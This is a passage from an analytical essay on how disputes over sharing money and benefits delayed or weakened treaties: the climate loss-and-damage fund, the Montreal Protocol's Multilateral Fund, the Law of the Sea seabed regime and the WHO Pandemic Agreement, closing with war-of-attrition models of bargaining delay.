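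The dispute over loss and damage may have done some indirect harm by making rich countries wary of any official measure of past emissions. In Warsaw, Brazil asked for the UN's scientific panel on climate change to develop a method for calculating each country's historical responsibility, which governments could use when preparing their pledges. The G77 supported the idea, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada, Norway and others refused to consider it. They probably feared compensation claims, but they also had a simpler motive, since such a method would have implied larger emissions cuts for them. The parties still have no agreed way to compare pledges for fairness.

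Removing liability from the demand in 2015 was not enough. Rich countries still refused a facility in 2021, and they agreed to a fund only when it also had no fixed contributions. The islands had expected some delay, since under their own formula the first payments would have come no earlier than 2004, ten years after the convention took effect, and later if the sea rose slowly. Measured against that date, the first grants will be about 22 years late. They will also come from a much weaker instrument than the pool the islands had proposed, with no levy and no rule for dividing the cost.

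## The Montreal Protocol: a payment that brought countries in

When the small islands first asked for a compensation fund in 1991, the Montreal Protocol already had a fund with a set share for each donor. This 1987 treaty limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1990 developing countries demanded money and technology in return for accepting its limits. Rich countries agreed that year, and China and India, which had stayed out, joined by the middle of 1992. The protocol fits the warning about distributive demands less well than any other environmental treaty.

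The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. CFCs drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and cataracts everywhere, whichever country released the chemicals.

### The 1987 terms and the two absentees

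Under the 1987 text, industrialised countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s and freeze their use of halons, gases used in some fire extinguishers. Article 5 let developing countries delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, as planned.

The grace period gave developing countries time but no money. When it ended, their factories would have to buy substitutes that a few Western companies were patenting. Developing countries also resented the limit per person. One delegate complained that his country had to stay 70% below the developed countries' level and had turned away investors, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that industrialised countries had caused about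 90% of the ozone damage.

At a conference in London in March 1989, China and India warned that they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of their costs. Their absence did little harm at first, because the treaty's members already made and used over 90% of the chemicals. But China and India had more than a third of the world's people, few of whom owned a refrigerator yet. Supplying them with refrigerators that used CFCs could eventually have undone the cuts elsewhere.

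### The American refusal and its reversal

In May 1990, at a preparatory meeting in Geneva, the United States opposed a new fund. A White House spokesman told the Associated Press (1990) that using the World Bank's existing mechanisms made more sense, but the Bank replied that it lacked the resources. The administration also worried about setting a precedent for the climate treaty talks, which were about to begin and would involve far larger sums.

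Congress, the UN and allies including Margaret Thatcher lobbied President Bush to change his position. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in a May 1990 column that generosity here would be "inexpensive, easy, and even to our own benefit". On 15 June, five days before the final talks opened in London, the White House agreed. An administration source said officials had realised that refusing would keep China and India out of the strengthened treaty, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990).

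*Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (1990) lists Bush's three conditions for such a fund. Scientists had to understand the cause of the problem, the treaty had to be likely to solve it, and the cost had to be "reasonable and predictable". The World Bank would run the fund, and nobody was to treat it as a precedent. In his opening statement to the delegates in London, William Reilly, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), repeated these conditions and added that they "may not be satisfied" in other cases.

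### What the parties agreed in London

The parties created a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and agreed to add up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The text names no country, but the extra money was widely understood to be for China and India. *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that China had just estimated its costs for the first three years at about $40 million, close to UNEP's own figure. The other $40 million was for India. Thatcher also tied money to membership in her opening speech, offering at least $9 million from Britain and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

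The donors divided the cost using the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN budget, and capped any one country's share at 25%. The United States would pay $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million and Iceland $18,829. Developing countries within the Article 5 limit paid nothing.

Technology was harder to settle than money, at least for India. Its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with the United States and others over how developing countries would get the substitutes. One delegate protested that rich governments could ban exports of harmful technology yet claimed they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology. The United States made a last-minute concession on technological help, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Roanoke Times. The final text obliges each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure the transfer of the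 best substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions". This is weaker than a right to the patents, but Gandhi said it met many of India's concerns. She and the Chinese delegate promised to recommend that their countries join.

The parties also wrote that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. The climate convention contains almost the same sentence, but the Montreal Protocol adds a procedure. A developing country that cannot comply for lack of help may notify the secretariat, and the parties must decide at their next meeting what to do. Until then, nobody may open a non-compliance case against it. A government can therefore blame a lack of money, but it must do so formally, and the other parties must examine the complaint.

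Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of each group. Either group can therefore block a decision, but no single country can. Five years later, the United States and some EU countries rejected a similar double-majority rule in the climate talks.

The dispute over money did not delay the London deal. The treaty required a first review in 1990, and the parties finished it on the planned last day. They replaced the 1987 target of halving CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 and added two solvents to the treaty. Thirteen countries wanted the phase-out by 1997, and the European Commission called the agreed schedule insufficient. But developing countries' demand for money does little to explain the slower schedule, because the United States had itself proposed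 2000 and developing countries had ten extra years whatever date the others chose.

### Paying for a factory to change chemicals

Like the climate convention, the ozone treaty promises to cover "agreed incremental costs", and its executive committee decides which costs qualify. The parties drew up a list in London that includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining and, for a limited period, more expensive raw materials. The committee must also take savings into account.

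Suppose the owner of a refrigerator factory replaces the CFCs in the insulating foam and cooling circuit with a substitute. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New foaming and filling equipment | $900,000 |
| Licence for the new process | $100,000 |
| Retraining | $50,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, $150,000 a year for two years | $300,000 |
| Less savings from reduced leakage | −$50,000 |
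| **Grant** | **$1,300,000** |

The owner still pays for steel, wages and everything else the factory would have needed anyway. The owner also pays for any second production line, because that expansion is not a cost of giving up CFCs. The executive committee has to approve the grant because it exceeds $500,000, and the committee can check afterwards whether the factory has stopped buying CFCs.

From 1999 the fund also paid governments to close the plants that made the chemicals. It agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million in yearly instalments, provided each kept its production within a falling limit.

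### Joining, paying and phasing out

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The parties raised the fund to $200 million the month China joined (Hansard, 1991), and later to the full $240 million. Seventeen countries joined in the first year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

The formal amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, about seven months later than the parties had hoped, because too few had ratified it in time. The delay did little damage because the parties had already started an interim fund in January 1991, and the stricter limits on chemicals already in the treaty did not need ratification.

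The donors were slow to pay and soon tried to change the arrangement. India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* reported that developing countries walked out of a meeting in July 1992 after Britain and the Netherlands suggested merging the fund into the World Bank's Global Environment Facility. According to the same site's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments and unwilling to promise more when countries met in Copenhagen that November. This time the United States sided with the developing countries against the merger. The same meeting brought the industrialised countries' CFC phase-out forward to 1996. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, complained that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. The fund had $510 million for all countries over three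 years, so it was never going to pay India that much.

The fund has nevertheless continued for 35 years. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Actual payments are lower because unspent money carried into a new budget is counted again. The fund had paid out about $900 million by the time developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

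Production fell in rich countries first. Chinese and Indian output grew during the grace period, as the treaty allowed, and then declined until developing countries' phase-out date of 2010. The Ozone Secretariat puts the overall phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. However, in 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of one banned CFC. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions fell again after the authorities acted against illegal producers. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

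### The conditions around the payment

Besides the fund, trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that these rules kept manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty. The rules also affected outsiders more severely as membership grew. South Korea, an exporter of cars and electronics that joined in 1992, is the usual example of a country that the trade rules led to join. Some proposals for AI agreements copy this combination of help for members and restrictions on non-members.

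The market also made agreement easier. A few chemical companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Many of these were available or nearly so by 1990. Governments could count the factories that needed converting and estimate the cost, whereas climate finance is open-ended because nearly every part of an economy uses energy.

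The United States, the largest donor, also had a strong interest in protecting the ozone layer. In 1991 the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than 200,000 additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States over fifty years. In the late 1980s it had estimated that the treaty's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs, and that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile even if no other country did so. The American share of the enlarged fund was about $20 million a year, while a new American tax on CFCs was expected to raise $400 million in 1990 alone.

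### Which condition mattered most

Scholars disagree about how much each condition mattered, partly because they set out to explain different things. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), mainly asks why countries join treaties and stay in them. He gives the trade restrictions a central role because they were a credible threat and made leaving costly, but he also thinks the payments were needed to make joining worthwhile for developing countries. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in 1987, credits several causes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), stressing the work of scientists, American and UN leadership, and a treaty that the parties could revise as evidence came in. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on the expert panels, in which industry engineers worked out how much each sector could cut. Their reports showed governments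 that deeper cuts were feasible, which helps explain why the parties kept tightening the limits.

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, focuses on China and India. He says the treaty's success can be attributed to the bargain over the fund and technology, but he doubts that other treaties can copy it.

The list of members before the London meeting helps separate the effect of the payment from that of the other conditions. The first table of contributions lists 23 developing countries that owed nothing, among them Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria. All had joined before there was a fund, although some may have expected one. The grace period and the trade rules were apparently enough for them. China and India had their own CFC producers and huge domestic markets, so trade bans threatened them less, and they had said in advance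 what payment they wanted for joining. Without the payment, they probably would not have joined, or would have joined years later under trade pressure.

The payment worked quickly because donors knew roughly what they would owe and what they would get for it. The first $80 million increase depended on new countries joining, and each later grant paid to convert a particular factory. The parties still bargain over money, and the cost has grown since they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. An expert panel put developing countries' needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

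## Seabed minerals and pathogen samples: two treaties held up by benefit sharing

Under the Montreal Protocol, donors paid to convert particular factories and could check the results. In two other treaties, developing countries asked for something less definite, a share of goods that rich countries' companies might produce in the future. In the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, the goods were metals from the deep seabed. In the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, they are vaccines, tests and medicines. The seabed convention took effect in 1994, without most of its sharing duties. In November 2026 the Pandemic Agreement was still not open for signature.

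### The common heritage and its mining company

Most of the 1982 convention is about ships, fishing and maritime borders. It gives coastal states control of the fish and oil within 200 nautical miles of their shores and allows all ships, including warships, to pass through international straits. Part XI covers the seabed beyond national control, where potato-sized lumps of rock contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that no single country should own these minerals. The General Assembly adopted the idea in 1970, calling the minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Under Part XI no state may claim them, and mining must benefit everyone, especially developing countries.

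The drafters created an International Seabed Authority to license miners and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company or state that wanted a licence had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Applicants had no reason to divide the area unfairly because they did not know which part they would keep.

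The Enterprise would have had sites but no money or equipment. The convention's members therefore had to finance its first mine in proportion to their UN dues, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Each contractor had to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't find an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that mined a reserved site had the same right to buy.

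Part XI also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. For roughly the first twenty years of seabed mining, the ceiling on nickel would equal five years' growth in world consumption plus 60% of the growth after mining began. If consumption rose by 30,000 tonnes a year, all seabed miners together could produce 150,000 tonnes plus 60% of 300,000, or 330,000 tonnes, in the tenth year. Zaire and Zambia wanted such limits, but so did Canada, then a leading nickel producer, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries.

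### The American refusal

In January 1982, President Reagan objected to the compulsory sale of technology and to anything in the treaty that would deter mining. He also objected that the United States would have too little influence in the Authority, and that three quarters of the members could later amend the mining rules for everyone without the U.S. Senate's approval. The last two complaints were about control, and a seabed treaty without any benefit sharing could have provoked them too.

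In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it over the seabed, while Israel, Turkey and Venezuela had other reasons. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. Several of these states passed laws to license their own companies instead.

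The countries that stayed out of the convention lost little. In March 1983 the United States declared its own 200-mile zone and said it would treat the convention's navigation rules as customary law, so it did not need to join to rely on them. Developing countries protested that the convention was a package, and that they had accepted free passage for foreign navies partly in return for Part XI. But they could do little about it, because they could only deny warships passage through a strait by trying to stop them.

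### What the 1994 agreement removed

The convention needed 60 ratifications. The 60th came in November 1993, and the convention was due to take effect a year later. Almost all the ratifications were from developing countries, so the Authority would have opened without most of the countries that could pay for it or mine anything. The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks in 1990, and on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention was due to take effect, the General Assembly adopted a second agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

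The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) officially concerned only how to implement Part XI. But its rules prevail wherever they conflict with those in Part XI, and any state that ratifies the convention afterwards also accepts the agreement. This let governments rewrite Part XI without using the convention's amendment procedure.

| Subject | 1982 text | After 1994 |
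|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell it on request | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts only through joint ventures |
| Contractors' fees | $1 million a year from the start of the contract | No such fee before commercial production |
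| Amending the mining rules | Three quarters of members can bind the rest | Rule dropped |
| Council decisions | Large majorities or consensus | Any main interest group can also block a decision by majority |

The largest investors in seabed mining form one of the council's interest groups. They hold four seats, and any three of them can block a decision. The United States is guaranteed a seat if it joins, because it had the largest economy in 1994.

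The drafters removed the duties to hand over money and technology before any mining began, but kept some redistribution, including shares in future income. The Authority still reserves half of each surveyed area, must still share out its royalty income, and can help developing countries that lose income from mines on land. Under a separate duty, which the drafters left unchanged, coastal states must pay up to 7% of the value of oil, gas or minerals they extract from the continental shelf beyond 200 miles.

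Industrial states then joined quickly. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, Germany accepted the new agreement in October 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. This is fairly strong evidence that the duties in Part XI had kept them out. Another cause was the end of the Cold War, after which many developing countries also lost interest in a planned mining economy. The General Assembly gave "a growing reliance on market principles" as a reason for the change.

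The United States signed on 29 July 1994 but has never ratified. A Senate committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has not voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, said they opposed it, and opponents still complain about the payments on oil from the outer shelf. Removing what the American government had objected to was not enough to get the treaty through the Senate.

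Part XI caused only part of the twelve-year delay. Even the states that liked it took eleven years to supply 60 ratifications, although 130 had voted for the convention. But the industrial states stayed out the whole time, and most would probably have joined in the 1980s without the disputed duties. The delay did little practical harm, because governments followed most of the other rules anyway and metal prices fell too low for seabed mining to be profitable. When Russia provisionally accepted the 1994 agreement, it declared that industrial mining was at least ten to fifteen years away, and thirty years later no company had begun it in the international area.

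The duties that developing countries gave up would therefore have brought them nothing so far. But these countries lost a stronger claim on a future industry, which could still matter. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, outside the Authority.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

To make a vaccine, a laboratory needs a sample of the virus or, increasingly, only its genetic sequence. The country where an outbreak begins has both, but most companies that can make the vaccine are elsewhere. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts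 promising benefits such as a share of the vaccines they produce.

Under Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, governments would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They promise rapid sharing of samples and sequence data and, "on an equal footing", rapid and fair sharing of the benefits. The system's name is Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. In the treaty text carried by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), Article 12.6 sets out what would happen once WHO declares a pandemic emergency:

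- Each participating manufacturer gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it is producing for the disease.
- At least 10% of production goes to WHO as a donation.
- The manufacturer reserves the remainder for WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility" according to its nature and capacity.

Under the 20% target, a company making 100 million doses a month would aim to set aside 20 million for WHO to distribute by risk and need. It would have to provide at least 10 million of these free, because the 10% share is a firm minimum.

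The manufacturers must sign legally binding contracts with WHO, but Article 12 mentions only "participating" manufacturers and leaves open how a company becomes one. For smaller emergencies, and for licences to factories in developing countries, the negotiators agreed only that the rules would include "options". An annex was to settle these questions and define a pathogen with pandemic potential. In Article 12.3, the negotiators called for both "traceability measures and open access to data". These are hard to combine because tracing who uses data normally requires knowing who the users are.

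### Three deadlines

Governments began work on the agreement in December 2021 and planned to finish in May 2024, but they missed that date because they disagreed on several subjects. The unfinished draft that WHO presented to the 2024 World Health Assembly, its annual meeting of member states, states that the negotiators had worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". They dropped this principle a year later, when they agreed on a full text on 16 April 2025 and left the annex for later. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee of the Assembly approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next day. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, took no part.

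When it adopted the agreement, the Assembly asked a new working group to deliver the annex by May 2026 (WHO 2025). The group began meeting in July 2025 and did not finish. According to the Third World Network, its members agreed on 1 May 2026 to ask for more time, then argued for most of a day over the wording of the request because Pakistan, Namibia, Brazil and others wanted the mandate to mention contracts with manufacturers.

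The May 2026 Assembly extended the talks by up to a year, allowing adoption at a special session in 2026 or at the next regular Assembly in May 2027. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that the African countries wanted to finish in 2026, while the EU expected to need until 2027. The EU said it had worked hard on possible compromises and had hoped to conclude in May 2026.

The group met again in July, September and November. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) describes a calm September session that brought views on definitions and laboratories closer but produced no consensus, with some delegations seeing no reason to hurry given the stakes. The ninth session ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).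 Three more sessions will follow in January, February and March. An Ebola epidemic, mostly in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had killed nearly 5,000 people by early November, according to NDTV's *Ebola Reminder Of Urgent Need To Finish Pandemic Treaty* (2026). Even a finished agreement would not oblige companies to set aside 20% for such an outbreak unless WHO declared a pandemic emergency.

### When the company signs

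Nearly everyone accepts that manufacturers will sign something. The main dispute is whether they must sign before they see the data.

The African Group wants what it calls a federated model. Countries or regional centres would keep control of their samples and data, and a manufacturer wanting to use them would need an access agreement with the country or regional centre and a benefits agreement with WHO. Other developing countries share this aim, but some prefer a different design. Bangladesh, for example, supports a WHO-run database with registered users. In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September session asked for standard contracts. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, said there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side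 has committed to".

At the May Assembly, Namibia complained that access obligations might be worded with "shall" while benefit-sharing provisions used "options" and "where available". This fairly describes some of Article 12, but not the 10% donation. Climate negotiators had fought over the same kind of wording in Paris.

The EU opposes making contracts a condition of access and proposes a "hybrid model" instead. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the "transactional approach" behind such contracts. Pakistan, which opposes the hybrid model, described it in May as parallel open and closed routes to the data, and argued that this would protect the privileges of a few manufacturers. The open route is the main point of disagreement, because a company that can get the sequence that way has less reason to sign a contract.

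The drug industry also wants open data, and its best evidence is the response to the coronavirus. Chinese scientists published the genome in January 2020, and companies could start on vaccines within days. David Reddy, the head of the industry's international federation, says this "worked incredibly well" (quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), whose headline wrongly says the treaty is signed). Scientists outside the industry have a related worry. Amber Scholz of the Leibniz Institute points out that researchers studying how a virus enters cells have to combine viral data with data on human proteins, which becomes harder if some of the data is available only under contract.

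Vaccines were developed quickly in 2020 and 2021, but rich countries bought enough to cover their populations several times over while poorer countries went short. Reddy's example therefore supports open data as a way to develop a vaccine, but does not address the complaint about who received it.

James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the sequence data open and attaching conditions to the sale of products. A company could use any sequence, but it would have to sign a contract guaranteeing some degree of equity before selling the resulting vaccine in a country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that WHO would end up chasing companies years later, when "they can just say no". A company would find it hard to refuse if the EU or Japan required the contract. But if only poorer countries required it, the company might not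 sell there, leaving them worse off than before. Love's plan therefore depends on the rich governments that have resisted conditions on the data.

### A treaty that nobody can sign

Postponing the annex made adoption possible in 2025, but under Article 31.2 states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. Nor can they accede, meaning join without signing first, because Article 32 allows accession only after the signature period closes. Once states can join, the agreement will take effect thirty days after the 60th ratification.

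Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the agreement will probably not take effect before late 2028. WHO's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to take effect. The Assembly has only urged governments to follow the pandemic agreement voluntarily if a pandemic comes before it takes effect.

The rule on signing gives developing countries some protection. Without it, rich states could have brought the rest of the agreement into force and let the talks on sharing drag on, much as the maritime powers used the rules on navigation while ignoring Part XI. But the rule also delays every other duty, including those on hospitals, regulators and laboratory safety, until the annex is agreed.

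The rest of the text was complete when the agreement was adopted in May 2025, so the delay since then is due to the dispute over access and benefits. That cause is clearer than the role of money in any delay to the climate talks. The cause of the 2024 delay is harder to identify because much of the draft was still under negotiation.

In 1982, by contrast, governments wrote the sharing rules out in detail, put them to a vote and lost the support of the countries that would have had to carry them out. The World Health Assembly could also pass detailed rules over such objections, because it can adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority and developing countries have about that many votes. But a company in Germany or Switzerland signs contracts with WHO only if it wants to or its government makes it, so if those governments stayed out, the annex's members would be promising vaccines they mostly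 could not supply.

### What would remain without the exchange

Governments could remove most of Part XI's duties because the rest of the convention did not depend on them. Ships can pass through straits, for example, whether or not countries share seabed minerals. The pandemic exchange is different because sharing samples early is a safety measure, perhaps the most useful one in the agreement. The vaccines given in return can also protect rich countries by containing an outbreak near its source, if they arrive in time.

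Without Article 12, governments would still have to plan for pandemics, watch for new diseases, prevent infections passing from animals to people and keep laboratories safe. These duties are sensible, but many are vague. Article 4, on prevention and surveillance, requires countries to strengthen their measures "progressively" and "subject to the availability of resources". The International Health Regulations already oblige nearly all countries to detect outbreaks and report them to WHO within 24 hours.

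Benefit sharing did not displace stronger rules on prevention either. Developed countries wanted a separate annex on prevention and surveillance. According to the Third World Network, most developing countries opposed it, the result was a promise of non-binding guidance, and nothing in the text assures those countries of extra money for this work. Surveillance on farms and in markets costs money for the countries that have to do it. If rich countries had also refused to share vaccines, poorer ones would have had even less reason to accept stricter duties.

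The other possibility is to keep the duty to send samples and drop the benefits. Developing countries have repeatedly rejected this, and Indonesia's refusal to send samples in 2007 shows that a country can act on this objection. The release of the coronavirus genome is a weak counterexample, because the Shanghai laboratory released it without official permission and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day.

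Some countries would share samples for payment even without the agreement. The United States has been signing bilateral deals that exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares these deals to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. The deals undermine the annex by giving the largest drug market a supply of samples without the 10% donation. They also suggest that removing benefit sharing from the treaty would not make samples free. Countries would bargain one at a time, and a poor country with an outbreak and a shortage of medicines would struggle to hold out for vaccines that don't exist yet.

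## How much of the delay the disputes over shares caused

The argument over vaccines is holding up a pandemic treaty whose other articles are complete. No single dispute has held up a climate treaty in quite the same way, so it is harder to say how much delay the climate disputes caused. The table gives the number of years from the first clear demand to a settlement, even a poor one.

| Demand | Years to settlement | Stalled or thinned | Who blocked | What unlocked the deal |
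|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targets for developing countries (Kyoto) | Settled at COP1, 1995 | Thinned, and in force about 3 years late | US Senate | Russia's ratification |
| Duties that follow the 1992 lists (Copenhagen to Paris) | 8 (2007–2015), 6 of them past the deadline | Both | China and India on one side, the United States and Japan on the other | Self-chosen pledges and the American-Chinese announcement |
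| A new sum for climate finance (Paris to Baku) | 9 (2015–2024), on schedule | Thinned | Donor countries | A higher last offer, and fear of a lower one later |
| Compensation for climate damage | 31 (1991–2022) | The fund stalled and thinned | United States, EU and other donors | No liability and no fixed contributions |
| A fund for giving up CFCs (Montreal Protocol) | About 1 (1989–1990) | Neither | United States | A limited cost, and the risk of losing China and India |
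| Shares in seabed mining (Law of the Sea) | 27 (1967–1994) | Stalled, then thinned | United States and other industrial states | Dropping most duties to hand over money and technology |
| Vaccines in return for samples (Pandemic Agreement) | 5 so far (since 2021) | Stalled | EU and drug companies on one side, the African Group and others on the other | Nothing yet |

Choosing the starting years involves some judgement. Indonesia first withheld virus samples around the start of 2007, so one could also say the argument over vaccines has lasted almost twenty years.

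The delay depended mostly on whether the parties had made other duties wait until the demand was settled, and much less on how long the demand had been open. The islands' claim for compensation stayed open for 31 years, longer than any other, yet it held up no climate treaty. The pandemic dispute is much younger, but it blocks the whole agreement because nobody can sign until it is settled.

All seven cases are known for their disputes over shares, so they can't show how often treaties run late without such disputes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN adopted in 1996, contains hardly any demands for money or technology, but it has still not taken effect because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

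### Why governments that want a deal may still wait

Most sides in these disputes would have gained from settling early. Economists explain the delay as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side's losses grow every day it holds out and the first to quit gives up the prize. They took the idea from biologists, who used it to describe animals fighting over food or territory.

Suppose two blocs each lose an amount c every year until they sign a treaty. They have settled everything except which will pay the other a transfer T. Either can give in at any moment, and both care as much about next year as about this one.

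1. Bloc A considers holding out for a short stretch of time, a fraction dt of a year. This costs it c × dt.
2. Holding out pays only if B gives in during that stretch. A then receives T instead of paying T, so it is better off by 2T.
3. Let p be the yearly rate at which B gives in, so that the chance of its doing so in the short stretch is p × dt. A's expected gain from waiting is 2T × p × dt.
4. If this gain were larger than the cost, A would go on waiting, and B would do better to give in at once. If it were smaller, A would give in at once. A drawn-out contest is possible only if the two are equal, so p = c/2T.
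5. The same reasoning applies to B. The rate at which one bloc or the other gives in is therefore c/2T + c/2T = c/T, and the average wait is T/c years.

The last step holds because an event with a constant rate of one quarter per year takes four years on average to happen. So if T is $4 billion and delay costs each bloc $1 billion a year, they wait four years on average. If delay costs each bloc $8 billion a year, they wait six months on average.

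The length of the delay varies widely around its average. In the four-year example, there is about one chance in seven that the blocs are still deadlocked after eight years, even though neither has changed. Each bloc loses c a year for an average of T/c years, so its average loss is T. However high c is, a bloc does no better on average by holding out than by paying on the first day.

The result assumes that there are only two possible deals, that the blocs have the same costs and know it, and that no deadline ends the contest. It also assumes that the loser pays the winner, which is why the prize is 2T. If the blocs are arguing over which of them pays a bill to somebody else, the winner saves only T and the average wait halves, to two years in the first example and three months in the second. Many climate disputes are closer to this case, since the question is often who bears the extra cost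 of something like a wind farm. The game also has other solutions. If both blocs expect A never to give in, B gives in immediately and there is no delay.

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses a war of attrition to explain why countries put up with large budget deficits and high inflation for years. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but each group hopes that another will pay most of the increase. In the 1989 working-paper version, the delay depends on the groups not knowing how much it hurts their rivals. If everyone knew which group suffered most, that group would give in at once. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that its rival is tougher than it had hoped, until the group hurt more by the delay gives in.

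They also found that the groups wait longer when the final burden is more unequal, and don't wait at all if they will split it evenly. Help from abroad can end the contest quickly. A plan often succeeds after failing in much the same form, as the French one did in 1926 after a similar attempt in 1924. The Paris Agreement likewise took much the same form as the Copenhagen Accord. The other late settlements fit less well, because the poorer countries gave up much of what they had asked for on seabed duties and compensation before the countries that would have paid agreed.

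Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, applied the same idea to treaties. His two states argue over terms that will apply year after year, so the prize grows with the importance they attach to the future. Suppose the better deal is worth d more a year than the worse one, no deal costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount the future at a rate r. If they don't settle immediately, the expected delay is

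d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

where 1 is the total yearly value of cooperation that the states are dividing. With d at 1, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. At a discount rate of 5% it is two years.

Governments that care about the future are more likely to keep their promises, since they have more to lose if cooperation collapses. But Fearon's result means that they also have more reason to hold out for good terms. He expects states to bargain hard mainly over agreements they think will hold, because there is little point in fighting over terms that everyone will ignore. The 1992 lists had no end date, so a country that accepted a place in Annex I could expect to stay there. In Paris each government wrote its own pledge for a few years at a time. This lowered the stakes, which may help explain both why the parties could agree and why the agreement requires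 so little of them.

Fearon's model has only two possible deals, but he points out that states can usually offer something in between. If each knows how much the other loses by waiting, they should agree at once. Climate money is easy to divide. In Baku, donors raised their offer from $250 billion to $300 billion in about a day. Liability for past emissions is much harder to split, and so was a country's place on one list or the other. Disputes over sums mostly ended near their deadlines, while those over liability and categories went on for decades.

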